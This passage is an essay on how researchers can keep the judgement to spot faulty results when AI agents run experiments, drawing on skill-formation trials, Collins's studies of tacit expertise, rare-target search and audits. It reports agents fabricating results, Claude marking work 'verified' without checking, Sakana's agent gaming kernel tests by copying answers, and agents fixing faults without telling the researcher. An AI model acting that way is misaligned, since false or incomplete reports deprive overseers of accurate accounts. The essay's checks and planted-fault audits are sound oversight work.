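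This can happen even if the agents don't select results, since the supervisor may ask for summaries herself. In *The Runaway Train That Never Left the Station*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) writes that with one agent you read its output, and with two you compare their outputs. With eight, he needed a program to score the results, another to detect anomalies and a third to run diagnostics every 20 minutes, and he still found this insufficient. A person supervising that many agents mostly learns what the scoring program reports.

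The post *Outrunning your headlights*, by someone who works in bioinformatics, describes this experience most fully. Before agents, setting up an analysis took so much effort that people had to ask whether it made sense, which taught them what to expect from it. Now an agent proposes a method the researcher has barely heard of, in expert vocabulary and alongside weak alternatives that make it look good, and pressing Enter is easier than objecting. After a few rounds, the author writes, one is "almost entirely robbed of the ability to form an opinion" and can't tell whether a result is good news.

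This is one person's experience, and some of it isn't about losing judgement, because it concerns statistical methods the author had never used. The author also still catches mistakes in familiar kinds of work. For instance, when agents identified the types of individual cells, they tended to list marker genes from memory instead of comparing the cells with a standard reference collection. The author recognised this as a bad method, presumably from knowing how people normally do it.

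### Supervisors who no longer do the work

The best argument that researchers keep this judgement is that science already depends on it. Heads of laboratories often stop doing experiments once they have students to do them, and they go on judging the results for decades. If their judgement faded within a year of stopping, much of their advice would be useless, and people would probably have noticed. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study offers a little support, because full professors predicted experimental results about as well as their junior colleagues. But full professors may still run experiments, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of stopping.

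Supervising students also gives a professor richer feedback than reading agents' reports. A student might bring her a half-finished plot and mention that the run crashed twice. She can ask to see the raw output, and the next week she finds out whether her guess was right. An agent could supply all of this too, since it keeps better logs than most students, but what the professor sees depends on what she asks for.

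Schwartz caught faults in his physics project without touching a file, which is good evidence that an expert can judge work without doing it by hand. But he had chosen a problem he could solve himself, in a field where the right answer doesn't change from year to year, so his experience is little evidence of how well someone could judge results after three years away from a fast-moving field.

Supervising agents can also teach researchers new expectations. A commenter on the post *Human guided agentic research*, who studies the inner workings of models, lists the most common faults in agents' work. By far the worst is that agents revert to the field's standard techniques when the project has developed better ones, and roughly a quarter of the time the commenter has to send them back to the project's documentation. They also try to scale up an experiment as soon as they see a way to do so.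 Someone who had only trained models by hand would not know to watch for either fault. The commenter is starting to develop an intuition for how agents go wrong, though the one-quarter figure is an impression and covers only the faults the commenter noticed.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and published the results in December 2025. Some worried that they were losing deeper technical skills because Claude did so much of the work, and the company noted the paradox that people need those same skills to supervise Claude. Others felt able to check Claude's output because they had learned to do the work themselves, and a few still did some tasks without it to keep in practice. Most of these comments were about writing code, where a test often shows quickly whether the answer is right. Researchers seldom have such a quick check when they interpret experimental results,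 so the staff's confidence may not carry over to that work.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose a medical version of those occasional tasks by hand. They want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI turned off, and to measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. For a researcher, this could mean training a small model herself every few months, using current methods so that her expectations stay up to date. *Outrunning your headlights* suggests the easier habit of forming a strong opinion about the result before the agent starts. She can then learn from a wrong guess where her expectations have drifted, provided that the agent reports the run whether or not it worked.

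Casner and colleagues question whether the other obvious remedy, watching the automation more closely, would work. They cite growing evidence that people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails. If so, supervision may get harder as agents improve, because a researcher who finds a fault in one report in a hundred has less reason to read the next one carefully than one who finds a fault in every second report.

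## Can newcomers gain this judgement without training models themselves?

Someone who starts a career in machine learning now may leave the experiments to agents from the first week and never acquire this judgement. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after this problem, which differs from deskilling, where experts lose a skill they have stopped practising. Nobody appears to have compared beginners who train models with beginners who only direct agents, so the evidence comes from people who learned other things with AI help, and from sociologists who studied how physicists learn from each other.

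### Two students with equal papers

In Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), the astrophysicist Minas Karamanis imagines a supervisor with two new doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that would take the supervisor a month or two and should take a beginner a year. Alice reads the papers with a pencil, writes her own code and spends weeks on her mistakes. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. Their weekly updates sound alike, and at the end each has one respectable paper. But Alice can now look at a plot and know, before she checks, that its overall scale is wrong. Bob hasn't learned to do this, and without the agent he still has only the skills of a first-year student.

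Turning to a real case, Karamanis argues that Schwartz could supervise Claude's physics calculation because he had computed similar terms by hand for many years. Had Bob been in charge, Karamanis says, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known. He doesn't think better models will solve this, because somebody still has to know what the answer should look like. He uses agents himself and doesn't want to ban them, but he thinks it matters that his experienced colleagues did the slow work before they took up the tools.

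Alice and Bob are fictional, so the difference between them is assumed, but an experiment supports part of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code themselves. Among those with the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. The quality of a student's work may therefore not show how well they understand it, but Bob's supervisor could have checked his understanding in five minutes by showing him a faulty plot.

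The claim that Bob learned nothing is harder to accept, since the trials described below mostly find that people learn less with AI rather than nothing, and sometimes find that they learn more. Alice may also have gained less than the story suggests. She has spent one year on one kind of data, and learning to spot errors in it may not help her much with other kinds.

Schwartz is a single case, with nobody to compare him with. He had done such calculations by hand, but he had also written a textbook and supervised students, so we can't tell from his success which of these mattered. He agrees with Karamanis about beginners. He was relieved to hand the routine work to Claude, but he calls that work one of the main ways graduate students learn.

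Better models would make Bob's ignorance matter less if agents learned to find their own mistakes. If agents make fewer mistakes but still can't find the rest, Karamanis is right, and supervisors will have even less practice at catching them. Karamanis assumes, without showing it, that science will go on needing a supervisor who understands the physics.

### What programmers learned with an assistant

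Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. The others had the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

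The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17% and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. Because the study had so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

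The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. But of the skills they measured, debugging is the closest to noticing that a result is wrong. They suspect the gap comes from practice. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors, such as starting a Trio function without waiting for it, forced people to work out how the library behaves. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the two groups differed in more than the number of errors.

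Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
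| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the upper three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the lower three averaged 33%. Those who left the checking to the assistant did worst, even though they took longest. But people chose their own way of working, and those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were struggling. Anthropic therefore makes no causal claim about these patterns.

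*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a school trial that avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the kind of help at random. About a thousand pupils practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice than the control group, who practised without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without the tutor. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127%, and pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as the control group.

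Another trial in Fan's review, with 211 people, had a better result. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a similar division among competitive programmers. Signs of reliance on AI predicted slower improvement where AI seemed to replace programmers' own practice, but not where it seemed to complement it. Fan concludes that the outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but adds that no trial has yet assigned this at random.

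The effects of using AI can outlast the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 people to recall a line of code from their own submission. Right afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Forgetting a line of code matters little in itself, but people who can't remember what they did have little to compare their next result with.

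None of these people had to judge whether an experimental result was plausible, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers spent about an hour on one library. For people who delegate everything, the direction of the effect probably carries over to machine learning, but its size is much less likely to.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Experts cannot always pass on what they know by writing it down. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already built a simple TEA laser could build another in a few days. But nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory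 with a working laser, or by taking on someone from one.

The experts often didn't know which details mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), an interview with Collins, describes how a builder who followed the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) kept the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted close to the electrode on a metal frame and copied that. The experts could also think a detail mattered when it didn't. One group supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 on this, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

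Part of the trouble was that scientists withheld information they could have written down. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and one scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, though the first laboratory to follow it began by telephoning its authors. Once somebody has noticed that the wire must be short, they can tell others in one sentence. The laser is therefore good evidence that papers leave out essential knowledge, but weaker evidence that this knowledge can't be written down.

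Building a laser also differs from judging a result. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody needed experience to tell whether it worked. Collins later studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, and found no such obvious sign of success. The physicists were arguing about whether the detectors worked. Training a model is more like detecting gravitational waves, because a faulty run also produces a score.

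### Judgement from conversation

Collins's years with these physicists led him to the more hopeful idea that people can develop a kind of expertise by talking with specialists, without fully taking part in their work (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006, *Experiments with interactional expertise*). Collins was his own best example. He could not do the calculations or help build a detector, but for about ten years he went to nearly every conference in the field and talked physics over coffee and dinner. He came to think he could make reasonable technical judgements, much as reviewers and project managers do outside their own specialty.

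*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports two tests. In the earlier one, Collins and a gravitational wave physicist each answered seven technical questions set by another physicist. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers without names. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought his were the physicist's.

By 2015 Collins had drifted away from the field and wanted to know how much of his understanding he had lost. He and eight others answered eight new questions, such as how a tenfold increase in laser power would change a detector's sensitivity. Four specialists and Collins himself marked the anonymous answers, with a maximum score of 32.

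| Who answered | Marks from the specialists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 |

Collins had learned more about the subject by talking to the right people than the astronomers had from seminars and papers. His marking is even more relevant here, because it required him to recognise a good answer. Like the specialists, he marked the specialists' answers well above the outsiders'. But he was sure they had all got one question wrong, about why a detector might be put underground. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier and that specialists had since changed their minds.

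Both tests had few participants, and neither showed anyone data. Nobody asked Collins to find the fault in a plot or say whether a measured signal was too strong. The lack of data matters because people can learn to talk convincingly about things they can't see. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, report that when colour-blind people pretended to have normal sight, judges could identify them no better than chance. They had learned how other people talk about colour, but they still couldn't have picked out a red wire. Similarly, a newcomer might explain fluently why a loss curve steps down at the start of an epoch but overlook the step on her own screen.

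Collins and Evans wrote that article to answer two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, who hold that deep understanding always depends on practice. The critics had interviewed trainees who found it helpful to see their future workplace. Collins and Evans accept that seeing the work makes learning more efficient, but argue that longer conversations might have taught the trainees as much. Neither side has an experiment that compares talking, watching and doing for the same skill.

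Even if newcomers can gain this judgement through conversation alone, learning this way takes time and requires people who have trained models themselves. Collins and Evans themselves say that there could be no language of tennis without tennis players. A newcomer can learn from colleagues who trained models for ten years, but if her whole generation relies on agents, the next one will have fewer such colleagues.

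Readers probably learn some of what they need mainly by talking to people in the field. Physicists had already rejected Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves when he published a new one in 1996. The paper looked respectable, but Collins asked around and found that nobody except him had read it. Specialists ignored it because they no longer trusted Weber. Readers of AI-written reports need similar knowledge about agents, because some fabricate far more than others. A newcomer can learn from colleagues which ones do, without training any models.

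### Learning from other people's runs

A person who directs agents may see more runs in a month than a student used to do by hand in a year. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a reply to Shen and Tamkin, Goedecke points out that people who learn less from each task can still learn as much overall if they complete more tasks. If they learn 75% as much per task with AI, they break even by doing a third more tasks. He adds that many programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial slowed themselves down by retyping the assistant's code. Excluding those programmers, he puts the speed-up at 25%, close to the break-even point. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model, and current agents can multiply the number of tasks many times over. Still, he suspects that nothing really replaces working through the code by hand.

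Running more experiments helps newcomers only if each one teaches them something about judging results. Suppose one student runs 50 experiments by hand, breaks 15 and traces the fault in 12. A second student's agents run 1,000 experiments and break 100, but they repair 95 of these without telling her. She has seen twenty times as many runs as the first student but learned the cause of at most five faults. The other 95 faults are in the run logs, so she could overtake the first student by asking to see them.

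Newcomers can also study runs from outside their own laboratory. The forecasting test by Zhao, Li and colleagues used 682 real runs from public logs. A beginner could practise on such runs by looking at the first fifth of a loss curve, sketching the rest and then comparing the sketch with the real curve. Some evidence suggests that this judgement can be learned from outcomes alone. The small language model that Mule and colleagues trained never ran an experiment, but it learned to pick the better of two ideas from thousands of pairs with known winners, far more than a person could study carefully.

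People need quick, clear feedback to develop reliable intuition, and looking at a curve provides none unless they have already committed to a prediction. After seeing a final loss of 2.53, almost anyone can feel that they would have guessed about that, but someone who wrote down 3.1 beforehand has an error to explain. The supervisor in Karamanis's story advises both students to think about what the answer should look like before looking at what the code produced.

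A newcomer also has to see the raw results, including crashed runs and unlucky seeds. An agent's summary leaves out most of the variation she is trying to learn.

Finding the true cause of a strange result is harder. A public log may show that the loss jumped at step 40,000, but not why. A newcomer might guess that the learning rate was too high, and if nobody corrects her, she will remember the guess as fact. An agent's explanation is no better than a guess unless somebody has tested it, for example by changing only the learning rate and rerunning the experiment.

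Newcomers can be sure what caused a bad result if the fault was planted deliberately. A newcomer could have an agent train the film-review model 20 times and hide a fault in some of the runs, such as a learning rate ten times too high or test reviews copied into the training data. She reads the curves and scores, marks the runs she distrusts and writes down what she thinks went wrong before seeing the list of planted faults. She gets feedback within hours without writing any code. Fan's review includes a trial with 968 people that divided the work in this way, though for a very different skill. People practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

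Nobody seems to have tried the exercise with machine learning results. It would cover only faults that someone thought to plant, and, as with the airline pilots, practising on familiar faults may not help with new ones. It could also teach her that some faults can't be spotted from the score, because a run with only a few copied reviews would score about the same as a sound one.

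## Which expectations can be written down as checks?

Much of what an experienced reader knows could be written down as a list that a newcomer, an agent or a program can apply. Each row below turns one expectation from the earlier sections into a check.

| Expectation | Check | Who can run it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained language model treats all tokens alike | Compare the first loss with the logarithm of the number of tokens | Anyone with the run log | Most leaks, and every fault that begins later |
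| Model size and data determine the final loss | Predict it from a fitted formula or from smaller runs | Anyone who knows the size, data and tokenizer | Small leaks, and data unlike those behind the formula |
| Results vary by chance | Repeat the run with five new seeds | Anyone with the code and enough computing time | Faults that all the runs share |
| A well-tuned baseline is hard to beat | Give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method | Someone who knows which settings matter | Settings nobody varied, and leaks that help both methods |
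| A score stands for a whole number of right answers | Multiply the score by the number of questions | Any reader | Any false score that happens to be possible |
| Random labels leave nothing to learn | Shuffle the labels, retrain and expect the score of a guesser | Anyone with the code | Copied test examples, unless both copies get the same label |
| The report matches the experiment | Compare every number with the logs | A program or AI reviewer with the files | Code that does something other than the report describes |

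The shuffled-label check can miss duplicated reviews if the program shuffles the labels row by row. In the student's duplicated download, four in five test reviews had a copy in the training data. Shuffling by row would give the two copies of a review unrelated labels. The model would memorise the training copy's label, which would match the test copy's label half the time, so it would score 50%, as it would on clean data. To catch the duplicates, she would have to derive each random label from the review's text, so that identical reviews always share a label. The model would then score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, and she would know something was wrong. If only 30 of the 1,000 test reviews had copies, it would score 51.5%, less than one standard error above guessing, so a direct search for identical texts works better for small leaks.

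Comparing a report with its logs catches only numbers that conflict with the logs, which made up about 177 of the 1,479 fabrications (12%) in the audit by Chen and colleagues. The auditor found about 21 more by running the code and getting a different result. In most of the rest, the code did not do what the paper described, so the reported number could still match the log. The 12% may be somewhat too low, because the audit counted a claim with several faults only under the earliest stage that went wrong.

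A person who commissions an experiment can set a secret limit on its score. Luo and colleagues did this by flipping some of the test labels, which capped the score an honest experiment could get. They adapted the idea from a proposal to add noise to data to screen out p-hacked results (patterns that researchers find by trying many analyses). The noise also lowers the scores of sound experiments, so the person needs a clean copy of the test for the final measurement.

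An agent can run every check in the table, but somebody has to make sure that it did. Schwartz found that Claude would write "verified" without having checked. When he asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler calculation, it kept producing verification documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. It is safer to have a separate program run the check and save the output.

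### Writing down a range first

Automatic checks leave the reader with little to do, and she may stop thinking about what she reads. Recording a prediction gives her a reason to think. Before she opens a report, she looks only at the experiment's plan and writes down a range for the main result that she is 90% confident in, and another for the baseline. For the film reviews, she might write 85% to 88% for the model and 83% to 85% for word-counting. If the report then gives 97% for the model, she has to account for the difference herself before she reads the agent's explanation, which will probably sound reasonable.

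About two of every 20 results should fall outside such ranges. If six do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many only about 1% of the time. Either her ranges are too narrow, her expectations are out of date, or many of the reports are faulty. The logs of those six runs should help her find out which.

She could avoid every miss by writing 0% to 100%, so a fair score has to penalise wide ranges too. One standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the result fell outside it, and lower scores are better. For a result of 87%, the range from 85% to 88% scores 3 and the range from 70% to 100% scores 30. For a result of 90%, the narrow range scores 3 + 20 × 2 = 43, while the wide one still scores 30.

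The argument for this habit is based on Kahneman and Klein's condition that intuition needs clear feedback, not on a trial with researchers. The habit also doesn't help with faults that produce ordinary-looking results.

### Re-running reports at random

A team can look for faults that surprise nobody by picking reports at random and repeating their experiments. If 5% of reports are faulty and a re-run always exposes the fault, the chance that *n* re-runs find no faults is 0.95ⁿ. For 45 re-runs this is 0.099, so the team has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty report. The number of re-runs needed depends heavily on how common faults are and how reliably a re-run exposes them.

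| Share of faulty reports | Re-runs needed if every fault shows | Re-runs needed if half of the faults show |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 22 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |

Re-running a random sample of experiments measures how often reports are faulty but removes few of the faults. If 50 of 1,000 reports are faulty, re-running 45 would expose two or three and leave the other 47 or so. But if all 45 re-runs confirm their reports, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 6.4% of the reports contain a fault that a re-run would expose. A reader who checks only what surprises her can't make this estimate, because she never checks the ordinary reports. If each re-run costs as much as the original experiment, re-running 45 of 1,000 adds 4.5% to the computing bill.

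A re-run doesn't expose every fault, and which ones it exposes depends on what the team repeats. Running the same code with the same seed exposes numbers that never came from the code. Using new seeds also exposes a lucky run that the agent picked from ten. Neither would have caught the student's duplicated reviews, because the same code and data would give about 97% every time. To catch them, someone has to rebuild the experiment from its description, starting with the raw data, which takes much longer. Chen and colleagues note that experiments with long running times are hard to reproduce within practical limits, so the results that take longest to produce are likely to get the fewest re-runs.

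### Why readers miss rare faults

If agents improve until only one report in a hundred is faulty, readers will have to find faults they almost never see. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people search pictures much less accurately when the target is rare. According to Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, people can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in only 1–2% of pictures.

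The effect also occurs in professionals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

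Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they say a target is there. When targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence, but there was no clear effect on sensitivity. The size of the shift in criterion may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, so experience may not protect a reader from this effect.

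For example, two readers may be equally good at telling faulty reports from sound ones (a sensitivity of 2, in the usual units). Each reads 1,000 reports, ten of them faulty. The first uses a neutral criterion, and the second uses a stricter one after growing used to sound reports.

| | Faults caught | Sound reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion | 8.4 of 10 | 157 of 990 |
| Stricter criterion (0.8 units higher) | 5.8 of 10 | 36 of 990 |

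If a check takes four hours and a missed fault wastes 200, as assumed earlier, both readers lose about 1,000 hours. So becoming stricter about which results to check can be reasonable when faults are rare. It becomes a mistake when a missed fault wastes much more than 200 hours, for instance because other teams build on the result.

Another possible cause is a lapse of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and they attribute most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. That would fit the airline pilots, who made more navigation errors the more their minds wandered from the flight.

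### Faults planted on purpose

Real bombs are rare in passengers' bags, so airports use a system called threat image projection, which overlays stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs on the images of bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that the system gives security officers feedback and records the share of these fake threats they find. At many airports, officers whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport in the study, officers found 88% of the fake threats.

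That figure may overstate their performance, because some fakes are easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that about a third contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with bags. A planted fault in a research report could be just as easy to recognise as planted, for example if the planted number has more decimal places than the others.

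Laboratory experiments disagree about how much planting targets helps. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters and mixed in extra screens that always contained one. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (a different Chen from the one who audited AI-generated papers), used simulated tumours to compare one reader who also saw many planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every image. Planting raised both hits and false alarms, apparently because it made readers more willing to report a tumour without making them better at telling whether one was there. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

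Planting faults seems to help people find only faults of the same kind. When all of Becker's extra screens contained a T, students became no better at finding an O. Frequency matters for each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reader who practices spotting copied test data may therefore remain poor at noticing an untuned baseline.

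To plant faults in research reports, a colleague could take 50 sound reports and alter the code, logs and numbers of each to contain a known fault. The colleague mixes them in among 1,000 genuine reports and tells the reader that a report was altered as soon as she has judged it. The colleague also keeps a list of the altered reports so that nobody builds on a planted result. Caruso's findings suggest that the reader should not be told "this one was sound" after every ordinary report, because people's criterion shifted more when they got feedback on every case.

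The planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real faults she misses. If she catches 35 of the 50, her detection rate is 70%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. If she also finds seven real faults, there were probably about 7/0.70 = 10 in total, so she missed about three. This holds only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the planted faults are more obvious, the estimate of how many she missed will be too low.

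All of these experiments tested people looking at pictures, often for a few seconds each. A researcher who spends an hour with a report may behave differently, and the benefit could be much larger or smaller than 7.6 points.

### AI reviewers and what they all miss

An AI reviewer can read every line of the logs, and it doesn't tire after a thousand reports. But even with the logs and code, the one Luo's team tested raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects. The results also depend on how a reviewer uses those files. Chen and colleagues examined 49 AI reviews that had noticed a problem with a fabricated claim, and only about 4% pointed to a mismatch between the paper and its code. A team that wants a reviewer to check for such mismatches has to give it the code and tell it to compare the two.

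Adding more reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Schwartz had Claude and GPT check each other's work, and each caught errors the other had made. But all three models he used, Claude, GPT and Gemini, seemed unable to apply a standard convention for removing infinities from calculations like his, and all three failed to deal with a leftover log(4π).

Such shared blind spots make agreement among reviewers weaker evidence. Three reviewers who each catch 70% of faults, and whose misses are unrelated, would all miss a given fault 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If 10% of faults are invisible to all three, and each still catches 70% overall, then each catches 0.70/0.90 = 78% of the visible faults. Together they miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22³ = 11% of all faults, about four times as many as before. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly change that figure.

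People also share blind spots. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a second human searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. The remedy in both cases is to add a different kind of check, such as a re-run with new seeds, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has understood the text. A team can also measure shared blind spots by giving the planted reports to several AI reviewers and counting the faults they all miss.

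### Knowing what to check

The table contains only faults that people already know about. Repeating the runs with different seeds would not have exposed the impossibly fast kernels that Sakana's agent produced, because the kernels could copy the correct answer from the chip's memory on every run. It is easy to add "clear the memory before each test" to a list now, but before the incident somebody would have had to think of it. The next new kind of experiment will have its own weak point, which somebody will have to identify before it can go on the list.

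Schwartz had to name even standard checks for Claude, which suggests that much of the work lies in choosing the check. One was that the result must not depend on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce along the way. Another was that the new formula must reproduce the older approximation wherever the older one is valid. The checks were easy to state, and once Schwartz had named them, Claude carried out each in about five minutes, where Schwartz would have allowed a student two weeks.

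Part of this skill can go on the list as general advice, such as "find a case where you already know the answer". Karpathy's test with inputs of zero and the secretly flipped labels both follow that advice. But to follow it in a new experiment, someone has to invent the case, which requires understanding how the experiment could produce the right number for the wrong reason.

Occasionally running an experiment by hand might help maintain that understanding, because a person who builds an experiment runs into faults that nobody planted and has to find their causes. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who worked without AI met more errors and learned more. Schwartz now does all his research with language models, but he still writes some code himself, and he writes his own papers because it helps him think. He doesn't claim that this keeps his judgement sharp. Practice may also not carry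 over to unfamiliar problems, since the pilots who rehearsed puzzling instrument readings handled new ones no better than the rest.

Occasional practice also yields few lessons. Someone who trains four small models a year, and breaks them at the same rate as the hypothetical student who broke 15 in 50, will meet about one fault a year. A small, familiar model is also unlikely to teach her what could go wrong in an unfamiliar kind of experiment. She would probably learn more by doing one of the randomly chosen re-runs by hand, because she would be using current methods on a question she did not pick. If she rebuilds the experiment from the report's description and doesn't read the agent's code until the end, she may also find out whether that code does what the report describes.
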